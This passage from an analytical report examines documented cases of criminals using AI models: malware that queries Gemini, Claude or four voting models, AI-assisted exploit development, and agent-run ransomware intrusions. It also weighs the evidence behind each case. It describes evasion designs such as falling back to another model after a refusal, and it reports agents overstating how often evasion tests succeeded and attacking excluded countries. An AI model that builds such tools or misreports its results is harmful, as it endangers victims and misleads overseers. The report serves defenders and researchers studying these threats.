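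ESET's samples used the smaller model, whose encryption errors matter for weaponization because they complicate decryption. Raz and colleagues say the attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to suit the error, but that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. To make that adjustment, a criminal would need to know which error had occurred on which victim's machine. VECT's developers shipped one such mistake to everyone, whereas this design could produce a new one for each victim.

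People also did more of the work than "AI-powered" suggests. The researchers put the public key and the code for protecting each victim's encryption key in the program. Their prompt for the encryption script outlined the algorithm. The model chose among three attacks they had prepared: stealing, encrypting or destroying files. The prototype had no features for evading EDR, spreading through a network or surviving a restart, and the researchers did not study how it would get onto a machine or collect a ransom. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program won't work outside the laboratory.

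The model did succeed in varying the scripts, never writing the same one twice, even on the same machine. According to CyberScoop, the uploaded program got past all the major antivirus products. But the program that requested the scripts stayed the same, and ESET could add detections for it once it had a copy.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, and would have cost around $0.70 at GPT-5's price. Raz and colleagues argue that a cost this low could make small victims worth attacking. The figure excludes the cost of breaking in and collecting payment, neither of which the prototype used a model to do.

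### Malware that asks what to do next

PROMPTSPY, which ESET discovered in February 2026, is Android malware that uses Gemini to navigate a phone's screen. It doesn't need a model for its main purpose, which is to let an attacker see and control the phone, or to capture the phone's unlock code.

PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to help it stay running. On many Android phones, a user can lock an app in the list of recent apps, which keeps the system from closing it. The gesture differs between manufacturers, so a script that taps a fixed point on the screen will fail on many phones. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a text description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button, and Gemini returns a gesture and where to make it. PROMPTSPY carries out the gesture, sends back a description of the new screen, and repeats this until Gemini's output indicates that the app is locked. The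 user sees a loading message while this happens.

PROMPTSPY's use of a model is better than PROMPTSTEAL's because a fixed instruction would often fail here. ESET recorded PROMPTSPY's exchanges with Gemini and published pictures of the app locked in the list. One of Gemini's replies described the app as visible and gave a long press as the next step.

The two companies that analysed PROMPTSPY disagree on how much the model matters. ESET calls the AI feature a "relatively minor part" of the code, while Google Threat Intelligence Group presented PROMPTSPY in May 2026 as a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration". Google noticed that the code supplies the goal separately from the main prompt, so the developers could give Gemini other tasks on the phone. This is good evidence that they intended to, but the only goal ESET describes is locking the app.

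ESET thinks the developers wanted money and were targeting people in Argentina. Four samples came from there, and a website linked to the malware apparently imitated the American bank Chase in Spanish. Traces of Chinese in the code suggest that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's phone and said it might be a proof of concept. But it also found the address of a site, offline by then, that had probably distributed the malware, so some people may have installed it.

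### The families that came later

By autumn 2026, malware of this kind was still rare. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, expected to find dozens of documented families but found nine, several of them researchers' proofs of concept, according to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026). Months of searching then turned up 20 more samples that nobody had reported publicly. Talos says it has confirmed other families it has not yet published.

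The first one it published, CLOSEDQUORUM, chooses its next move by sending the same question to four commercial models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). Each model picks from a fixed list of actions, which are stealing data, injecting code or making the malware survive a restart. The action with the most votes wins, and DeepSeek's vote takes priority in a tie.

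The vote seems to gain a thief little, since an ordinary program could carry out all three available actions in a sensible order without it. The design does remove the need for a server that sends commands, which defenders would otherwise try to find and block. Talos confirmed by reading the code that the voting works as designed, but the sample had dummy keys, so nobody watched it run against a real target. Talos found no victims. It did find development versions with keys inserted, which suggests that each customer would get a personalised copy. It also found links between the code and posts about card fraud on criminal forums.

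VOLTA-AUTODOXER, which Talos also researched, uses a model to work out what a victim is worth, as GTG-2002 did with Claude Code. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*, the malware steals passwords, payment cards and other personal data, then searches the victim's email for shopping receipts to confirm a home address. It sends the results to a model, by default Claude Opus 4.6, and requests a list of the victim's valuables ranked by how much a thief could get for them. The malware's template has slots for each customer's keys and settings, so its author probably meant to sell it.

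Neither CLOSEDQUORUM nor VOLTA-AUTODOXER rewrites itself. Researchers have continued to build their own prototypes. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes one, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that learns as it spreads.

Malware can contain prompts without calling a model. Google's November 2025 list includes FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program for controlling someone else's computer. Its prompts are meant to mislead AI security tools that examine it.

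| Family | Who was behind it | What the model does | Did that part work? | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Unknown, perhaps criminal | Rewrites the malware | No success reported | None known |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | APT28 (Russian state link) | Writes commands | Apparently | Deployed in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Not named | Searches for secrets | Not reported | Deployed, victims not named |
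| HONESTCUE | Unknown individual or small group | Writes a downloader | Apparently, in tests | None known |
| PromptLock | New York University | Writes scripts and chooses the attack | Often, in the laboratory | None |
| PROMPTSPY | Unknown, probably criminal | Chooses gestures | Yes, in ESET's analysis | Possible, not confirmed |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Unknown, some criminal links | Votes on the next action | Only checked by reading the code | None known |
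| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | Unknown, probably a seller | Ranks the victim's valuables | Not reported | Not reported |

In November 2025 Google wrote that malware that calls a model marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Three months later it described the new families as proofs of concept and said it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". The table fits the later description better, because the two families that attackers certainly deployed used models for simple or optional jobs.

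### What happens when the model stops answering

Malware that depends on a commercial model stops working properly when the company cuts off its access. This probably happened to MalTerminal before anyone noticed it. MalTerminal used GPT-4 to generate either ransomware or code for remotely controlling a machine, and The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone ever deployed it. It contacted a service that OpenAI shut down in late 2023, so SentinelOne concluded that it was written before then and was the earliest known malware of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. PROMPTFLUX's developer seems to have anticipated this problem, because the program requests Gemini by a name that always refers to the latest stable version.

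The keys and prompts also make such malware easier to find. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how its researchers found MalTerminal by searching a year of VirusTotal files for text that looks like an API key or a prompt. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by accident. The researchers therefore used a language model to judge which prompts looked malicious. The company that issued a key found in malware can cancel it, which cripples every copy that relies on that key.

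Attackers have found several ways to reduce this risk. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, so losing them would cost its operators nothing, and Google describes a thriving black market in such keys. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key as long as their own server is working. CLOSEDQUORUM can keep running if one of its four model services fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). VOLTA-AUTODOXER checks Claude's reply for signs of a refusal and, if it finds one, tries a Chinese model and then Gemini. It is hard to disable because the model isn't essential to it. Without a key, it sends the stolen data to its operator unranked.

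A criminal who runs an open-weight model doesn't need an account that a provider could close. Raz and colleagues chose such models partly because they expected commercial providers to cancel their API keys. No company can withdraw the model either, so the criminal can keep using a version whose behaviour is familiar.

But the model still has to run somewhere, and the New York University team ran theirs on a separate machine with two powerful graphics processors, which the prototype reached over a network. In a real attack, that machine would be a server the criminal controls, and defenders could block it or police could seize it, just like the servers that ordinary malware uses. The criminal would also lose the cover that CLOSEDQUORUM gets from contacting well-known AI companies. Running the model on the victim's computer would avoid the need for a server, but even the smaller of the two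 models is a 14-gigabyte download and would be very slow on a typical office machine.

The models that write the scripts are also improving. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 would write malicious code, but the code was too unreliable for malware to run unattended. Both models date from 2023, so this is poor evidence about what a criminal could run in late 2026. The encryption errors in the PromptLock study are more recent, but the smaller model that made them was released in August 2025. Better models would make the scripts more reliable but would not change the other constraints.

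Malware might also use a model that the victim has already installed, as QUIETVAULT did with developers' AI tools. The victim supplies the computing power or the account, and the traffic looks like normal work. Raz and colleagues suggest restricting which AI services a company's machines may contact, watching access to sensitive files, and planting decoy files that no legitimate program should open. The network restrictions would stop PROMPTSTEAL at any organisation that doesn't use Hugging Face. They would do little against QUIETVAULT on a programmer's laptop, where the AI tool is allowed to connect and legitimate work can require it to read the files.

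## Have criminals used models to turn software flaws into working exploits?

Malware that queries a model still has to reach the victim's computer. An attacker can get it there with a stolen password, a deceptive email, or an exploit for a software flaw. A good exploit for a popular program is valuable because it can let an attacker break into many networks at once without tricking anyone.

### From a known flaw to a reliable exploit

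Someone who knows that a program has a flaw may not know how to trigger it. A public notice often gives little more than the program's name, the versions at risk and the flaw's severity. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, usually on a test machine its author set up. Criminals need an exploit that works on other people's machines, which run different versions with different settings and may have security software that blocks the attack.

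Attackers exploit few of the flaws that become public. According to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. Google's count is low partly because flaws can be difficult to exploit, but also because many are in programs that few criminals care about and some attacks go unnoticed.

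A model can easily write something that looks like an exploit and doesn't work. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed several flaws. In the following days people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that failed when security teams tested them. The posters had most likely used AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

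The work also depends on whether the flaw is public. An attacker has to find a zero-day or buy it from someone who has. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has fixed but that remains open on every machine without the update. Finding an n-day is much easier, because the fix shows roughly where the flaw was.

### The two-factor bypass

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals or states that it believed someone had developed with AI. Google found it among the exploits of several well-known criminal actors who were planning a mass attack together. The exploit was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw before the attack could begin.

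Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The script bypassed only the second requirement, so attackers still needed a valid password for each system, which limited the number of possible victims. But criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and the script would have let attackers use those that two-factor authentication had made useless. Google did not say how many passwords the group had.

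John Hultquist of Google explained that criminals tend to use zero-days in a single burst because extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they can't keep a flaw secret for long (Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026)). An exploit used this way has to work the first time on many systems, because the software's maker may release a fix before the criminals can correct their mistakes.

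This flaw probably made a reliable exploit easier to write. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second factor. A logic error of this kind usually behaves the same way in every copy of the program, whereas an exploit that corrupts memory may work on one machine and crash the program on another. Finding the two-factor flaw was probably harder than making the exploit reliable, so it matters a good deal whether a model found it.

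### What the code's style can prove

Google said it had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find and weaponize the flaw. It based this on the structure and content of the exploits. Besides the apparently made-up severity score, the script had detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, and many docstrings (explanatory notes inside the code) that read like teaching material.

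These details are good evidence that a model wrote the script. A person might copy a textbook style, but a criminal has little reason to invent a severity score for a private tool. Models learn from published security write-ups, which often include such scores.

The same details give almost no evidence of who found the flaw. The criminals may have given a model the tool's source code and asked it to look for weaknesses, or one of them may have found or bought the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The script could have the same docstrings and invented score in either case.

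Google's other argument is relevant to how the flaw was discovered. Many automated tools look for crashes or for places where a program handles input unsafely, and they tend to miss an exception that works exactly as its developer wrote it. A language model can compare the exception with the program's apparent purpose and detect the contradiction, but so can people who review code by hand. Suppose six in ten of the flaws that models find are logic errors, compared with three in ten of those that people find. The analyst's even odds would then become two to one in favour of the model, well short of high confidence. Google has not published the real proportions for criminals' discoveries, and probably nobody knows them.

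"Support" is also vague, since it could mean that the model found the flaw unaided or that it explained a few lines of code to a human reviewer. The Next Web went further than Google and stated as fact that the model had "surfaced a dormant logic error".

The criminals' conversations with the model could settle the question, but no company has published any. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* reports that the criminals used neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos. Hultquist told the magazine that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". This is plausible, since anyone can delete comments like those that linked this script to AI, but it also means nobody can say how many more there are.

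Google described the criminals as a group with "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", according to The Next Web. They already knew how to run a mass attack, so the model probably helped them find the flaw, write the script, or both.

### A hacktivist's exploit that worked

Anthropic could read the relevant conversations with GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to create an administrator account without a valid login.

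The flaw was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in a particular order or overlap in time. Race conditions are awkward to exploit because an attempt may fail through bad timing alone, and the attacker can't easily tell this from a mistake in the exploit. A test setup lets the attacker repeat the attempt and see what went wrong. Anthropic found that the actor had used Claude to write the exploit, debug it and build such a setup in one session. The exploit then worked on at least four victims' websites.

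This is stronger evidence than Google had for the two-factor bypass. Anthropic knows which model helped and what it did, and the exploit worked outside the laboratory. But Anthropic does not say how many sites the actor tried, so the four successes do not show how reliable the exploit was.

Anthropic doesn't say who found the flaw either. The actor had AI agents reviewing code, so one of them may have found it, but Anthropic credits Claude only with helping to develop and debug the exploit. Claude therefore shortened the work of getting from the flaw to an exploit that worked on real sites.

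Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it does not describe what this actor could do beforehand. The actor got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign did not depend entirely on the exploit, since the actor took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, through a search function that a campaign-management platform had left exposed.

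### Two espionage groups

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group probably based in Changsha, had Claude agents searching for new flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away. The agents examined network appliances and security products, wrote exploits for the flaws they suspected, and tested the exploits on copies of the products in the group's laboratory.

One part of this programme produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, because a model can misread code and report a flaw that isn't there. However, Anthropic reports that the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and produced working exploits for several families of appliances.

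The group also tried to exploit these kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic reports no success with the new flaws. The group did break into an education-technology company and a retailer, though Anthropic does not connect either break-in to a zero-day. In some cases the operators got in with weak or stolen passwords.

Two members were computer science students. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They probably understood much of what the agents were doing, but they could not have examined so many products day and night themselves. The model mainly saved them labour in finding flaws and demonstrating them in the laboratory.

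Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws that other people had already published and to check proof-of-concept exploits. This is useful because a group that collects exploits from the internet has to discard the ones that don't work, like the many broken PHP exploits, and checking them by hand is slow and dull.

Google concluded that the checking gave APT45 a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. But Google doesn't say whether the model only read the published code or the group also ran it. A model's prediction that an exploit should work is much weaker evidence than a successful test. Google also doesn't report that APT45 used any of these exploits on a victim. A company's security staff might send very similar prompts to find out which published exploits threaten their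 own systems, which makes it hard to apply any rule that permits demonstrations and forbids weapons.

### From a laboratory to 440 servers

The most detailed record of weaponization comes from an attack on PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server without a password. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set AI agents to work on the flaws. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but used a DeepSeek model.

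GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reconstructed a timeline in which the attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a victim's server in just under four hours. Over the next two days, the agents broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. They stole login credentials from 280 of the servers and gained the highest level of control over the network at 12 organisations.

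The attacker left the working files on an open server, where investigators found them. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the project moved from comparing the fixed and unfixed versions of the software, to a lab demonstration, to a tool for attacking hundreds of servers. The files show the order of the work, which Google could not see in the two-factor bypass script.

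They also show how much can go wrong after a successful demonstration. One file sorts 291 failed targets by cause:

| What happened | Targets |
|---|---|
| The exploit reached its last stage but produced no expected output | 161 |
| The exploit worked, but the attacker's next command failed | 60 |
| The server did not accept a necessary change | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other faults | 2 |

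The 60 servers where the exploit worked still presented different problems. The attacker lacked permission on some, and at least seven did not run Windows, which the attacker's command was written for. The project recorded each kind of failure, changed the code and retried, for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI helped mainly by reducing the human effort this took, and that the exploit technique was not new.

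Other attackers exploited PaperCut without this one's tools. watchTowr, a security company with its own decoy servers, recorded successful attacks using both flaws by the early hours of 31 August, and GreyNoise dates this attacker's empty workspace to that afternoon. The attacker also searched for public exploits, so the agents may not have had to work everything out from the fix. The Metasploit toolkit gained a module for testing the flaws, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*.

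The attacker did not fully control the agents. GreyNoise found victims in several of the 28 countries the attacker had listed to avoid. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, deploy ransomware or pass the access to someone else. Earlier attacks on PaperCut led to extortion, so this one may well have been criminal.

### Exploits without a human in between

In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent that was meant to find and exploit software flaws unattended. It compared popular web software before and after each security fix, wrote an exploit for the flaw it found, and launched the exploit at sites that had not updated. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate both discovery and exploitation. N-days, which are flaws that already have a fix, suit such a system because the model has far less code to read than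 it would when searching a whole program for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet.

Google found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* says Google did not establish that the thief used one of the system's exploits. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which the thief may have used instead. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, calls the users of such systems criminals and says Google did not disclose how many organisations the attacks had reached. Google has not identified the operator. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* adds that comments in a configuration file were in Russian.

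### Which step did the model shorten?

| Case | Actor | Step the model shortened | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass | Criminal | Writing the exploit, perhaps finding the flaw | Planned, probably prevented |
| GTG-50029 | Hacktivist | From a flaw to a working exploit | At least four websites |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Finding flaws and demonstrating them | Attempts, no reported success with new flaws |
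| APT45 | North Korean state link | Checking published demonstrations | Not reported |
| PaperCut | Unknown, possibly criminal | From a published flaw to mass use | At least 440 servers |
| exploit_agent | Unknown | Every step, if it worked as designed | Data stolen, method not established |

Criminals can also benefit when someone else's model finds a flaw. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found one in BeyondTrust's remote support software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within a week. The attackers didn't need a model to find the flaw, though they may have used models to write their exploits.

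Google's figures suggest that attackers' use of n-days is growing faster than their use of zero-days. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 10.6 and 17.6 a month. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 to 11 a month. If the totals include those zero-days, n-days rose from roughly 2.6 to 6.6 a month, or about two and a half times. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to turn published flaws into exploits more efficiently. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled during 2026, which gave attackers many more to choose from, so some of the increase might have happened without AI.

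## How well do the companies' accounts stand up to outside evidence?

Outsiders can rarely check what an AI company writes about an individual criminal, because they don't have the criminal's conversations with the AI. In 2026, however, several security firms investigated attacks in which criminals had apparently used AI, and recovered chat logs, code or records of the attackers' commands. None of the firms re-examined GTG-5004's ransomware kit, but their findings show whether people with different access, and different products to sell, find criminals using AI in the same ways.

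A headline about "AI ransomware" may refer to making malware or to running an attack, which are separate jobs. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, the Bitdefender researcher Marius Baciu uses three categories. He calls an attack AI-generated if a model wrote the malware, AI-assisted if people built the tools and used AI to work faster, and AI-operated if a model chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts.

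### Aur0ra's recovered chats

Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora) is ransomware from a group that Sophos calls GOLD OGRE. In late August 2026, Sophos recovered records from Cursor, an AI programming assistant, in which the attackers gave AI agents login details, targets and objectives. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, the agents mapped the victims' networks, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little guidance. In some networks they gained control of the domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware themselves.

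Two other firms, CloudSEK and Gambit Security, studied an Aur0ra operator's files, apparently from the same exposed server. CloudSEK (2026) found that the operator had broken into more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July, and had deep access at 17 of them. Gambit counted ten victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Because the firms seem to have shared a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, and adding their totals could count the same victims twice. They also differ on when the operator used AI. CloudSEK places the active use of Cursor in the final weeks of a record that runs to July, while the chats Gambit examined date from April and May.

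The server also held the encryptor, in versions for Windows and Linux. CloudSEK describes it in detail and notes that it is written in Zig, a programming language rare in malware, but does not suggest that a model wrote it. The operator had exploit code for at least a dozen flaws, most of it unmodified public proofs of concept.

Anthropic never said whether anyone had paid GTG-2002, but CloudSEK traced a payment from one of this operator's victims. A key inside the encryptor gave CloudSEK access to the record of a finished negotiation. It then followed the payment with TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, and found that Aur0ra had received at least one more. This is firm evidence that a victim paid a criminal who used AI. It doesn't show that the criminal used AI on that victim's network, or would have failed without it.

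Eyal Sela, a researcher at Gambit, estimated that Cursor made the operations 30 to 50% faster, according to KultureGeek's *Des pirates ont utilisé Cursor pour accélérer des attaques au ransomware Aurora*. That would save roughly two to five days on a ten-day job, depending on whether "faster" refers to the rate of work or the time taken. Gambit also found that the agent did not always achieve its objectives. Reuters checked part of the data and identified six of the organisations named in it, but could not establish whether each had lost data or had its files encrypted.

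### A laboratory for testing evasion

Sophos has high confidence that GOLD OGRE also used AI to test whether its tools could get past EDR. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory for such tests that probably belonged to the same group. The article does not name the owner, but Sophos links the work to known ransomware attacks, and many of the scripts were in Russian. Sophos noticed the laboratory because an unfamiliar machine registered under a customer's account was setting off alerts.

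The attacker set up one virtual machine with Sophos' EDR, another with CrowdStrike's and a third with none, for comparison. AI agents read security researchers' blogs, picked out techniques, tried them in the laboratory and reported the results. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The attacker and the agents produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques.

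This comes close to the cycle of testing and rebuilding that Anthropic found in the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, so at least one criminal has had something similar. The criminal's version was less automatic, because people reviewed the results and decided how to continue. Sophos concluded that these people, not the agents, directed the work.

The agents at first reported that most attempts failed. After several rounds they reported that nearly all succeeded, but the recorded test output did not clearly support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. The AI companies' case studies may have the same problem. Anthropic wrote that GTG-5004's tools could bypass EDR but did not describe a test. If Anthropic relied on what the seller or Claude wrote in the conversations, it used the same kind of evidence that proved unreliable in the Sophos case.

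At least some of the tools were good enough to use. Sophos (2026) reports that the same operator later used the laboratory's output to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos judged that none of the methods was new, but the agents had cut weeks of testing to days. That is a much bigger reduction than Sela estimated for Aur0ra's intrusions, perhaps because testing is more repetitive than breaking into an unfamiliar network.

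### Inferring a model from the timing

Bitdefender had no chat logs when it investigated an attack on a British school network in September 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group had broken in and connected the network to those of other schools. The attacker used only the encryptor, a few public tools and programs that come with Windows. Baciu gives no reason to think AI wrote the encryptor, which probably came from the ransomware's developer.

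Baciu's main evidence for AI is how quickly the attacker recovered from errors. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, and changed one part of it 49 seconds after that. Another 47 seconds later, the attacker ran a version rewritten for a different Windows tool. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

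An experienced attacker with a folder of prepared commands could be just as fast. But some of the mistakes do suggest a model. The attacker tried to reach the school's backup software through a port and a login method that don't match the maker's documentation, as if whoever wrote the commands had filled in the details from memory. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying commands from a chat window.

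A school's own staff would know even less. They could see that someone had encrypted their files, and perhaps recover some of the commands, but they could not see a model running on someone else's machine. Surveys that ask victims whether their attackers used AI therefore mostly measure what the victims suspect.

### A ransom nobody could usefully pay

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an extortion attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered a machine through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the machine for passwords and keys. The agent then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 records of settings that other programs relied on. It deleted the originals, left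 a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

Clark has good evidence that a model wrote the commands. Many included explanations of why a target was worth attacking, which people seldom write in code they will use once. When a login failed, the agent produced a 15-line correction 31 seconds later that fixed the actual cause. It also acted on text planted on the target that an ordinary scanner would have ignored. The more than 600 separate pieces of code were too many, and too well fitted to each result, to have come from a fixed script.

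The planted text suggests that the first machine was a decoy that Sysdig was watching. If so, Sysdig saw the commands sent to the database server but perhaps not the server itself.

The attack failed as ransomware. The agent's code displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not recover the settings by paying, just as payment could not recover VECT's large files. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that developers' documentation uses as an example. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, but the address has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may control it. According to a comment in the code, the agent had already backed up the databases to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

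Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought the headlines exaggerated how automated the attack was. According to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton points out that a person still directed the model, and that this person looked unskilled because they hadn't stored the decryption keys or given a Bitcoin address for the ransom. Walton presumably doesn't count the example address from the documentation.

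Clark's own account does not rule out this criticism. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it doesn't know how much the operator had specified in advance. It also did not see the agent find the database server's administrator password, which the operator may have supplied. The model clearly did most of the technical work once the attack was under way. The description "end-to-end" is harder to defend, because somebody had to choose the goal, and Sysdig did not see anyone negotiate or collect a ransom.

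Clark also argues that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". The case supports this claim for destroying a poorly protected database, but not for running a business in which victims expect to get their data back, because this operator could not have returned anything.

### CrowdStrike's four groups

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four previously unreported groups that had used AI agents in attacks between May and August. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* summarises each campaign. An attacker who spoke Spanish and English targeted at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. One Claude Code agent chose the next step from a prepared plan, and a second carried it out. A Chinese-speaking attacker built two systems of this kind and aimed them at government bodies in two countries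 and companies in Brazil and the United States.

The other two groups had simpler arrangements. Russian speakers started a seven-stage process with a single command and let Claude Code choose how to break in. They took corporate customers' data from an American software provider. An attacker from Indonesia had limited technical ability and relied on more than 800 sets of ready-made instructions for Claude Code, mostly from public repositories. The attacker sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but still compromised several Indonesian government domains. Compromising a domain could mean anything from altering a web page to reading officials' mail, so it is hard to judge how serious the attack was.

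CrowdStrike wrote that the two groups with simple arrangements had got into "numerous organizations". *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that the main limit on the scale of such a campaign is the budget for running the model, not the difficulty of building the software around it. This fits the costs other investigators have found, such as the few dollars per company that The Gentlemen's affiliate spent.

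The groups mostly used older versions of Claude and DeepSeek. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told reporters that newer models can be expensive and that legitimate users also choose older ones to save money. NDTV reported that the attacks did not depend on new techniques or unknown flaws. The attacks are therefore fairly good evidence of what criminals could do without the best models of 2026, but poor evidence of how much those models would help them.

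CrowdStrike also predicted that within 12 months low-skilled attackers would be able to run campaigns on a scale once limited to organised gangs and states. The Indonesian case gives this prediction some support, but it is one case, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

### Three cases in a year

These are all striking cases, the kind that firms tend to publish. Sysdig and Bitdefender each presented its case as the first of its kind that it had seen. Measuring how common criminal use of AI is would require a count that also includes ordinary cases.

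Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* comes closest to an outside check on the companies' accounts. Sophos monitors its customers' systems and investigates attacks on them. It reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, confirmed 34, and added four from other investigations. Attackers used AI as a tool in only three of these 38 cases. In the other 35, AI was the bait or the target. Most of those involved fake AI software, and criminals used Claude's name as the lure in 26.

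One of the three is the evasion laboratory. In another, the ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. People made mistakes like this long before they had AI. The attacker's commands also contained wordy comments of the kind models write, but Sophos considers the evidence circumstantial.

The remaining case is among the best outside evidence that a model helped build malware for a real attack. An intruder at a financial services company installed a remote-control program that received commands through Slack, the workplace chat service. Sophos matched it to a public code repository with two contributors, the developer and an account named "claude". The repository's history covers several days, during which the developer added and then removed a feature, encrypted the program's settings, made it more reliable on accounts without administrator rights,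 and replaced a suspicious internal name with a bland one.

Those changes are a small example of weaponization, and Sophos could date them. The intruder had entered through a machine that Sophos wasn't monitoring, but when the program arrived on a monitored machine, Sophos' software recognised its behaviour immediately. Anthropic's case studies describe similar weaponization, but outsiders can't use them to trace the code to a victim.

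| Case | Did AI build the malware? | Did AI operate the intrusion? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra | Helped develop and test evasion tools; no sign that it wrote the encryptor | Much of it, once people had broken in | Chat logs and the operator's files |
| 3AM | No sign of this | Probably some of it | Timing and content of commands |
| JADEPUFFER | Wrote the encryption code during the attack | Most of it | Captured commands |
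| CrowdStrike's four groups | Not the focus of the findings | Much of it, with varying supervision | The groups' exposed servers |
| Slack-controlled malware | Yes, under a person's direction | No sign of this | Source code and its history |

Sophos confirmed no case in which an agent ran an attack with minimal human involvement, and none in which malware called a model while running. But its count of three cases of AI use is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace. For example, a firm that investigated 1,000 attacks would count three cases if criminals had used AI in 300 of them and left recognisable signs in 1% of those, or if they had used it in only three and left signs in all three. Aur0ra's agents were operating inside networks in April, within the period Sophos reviewed, but the firm recovered their logs only in August.

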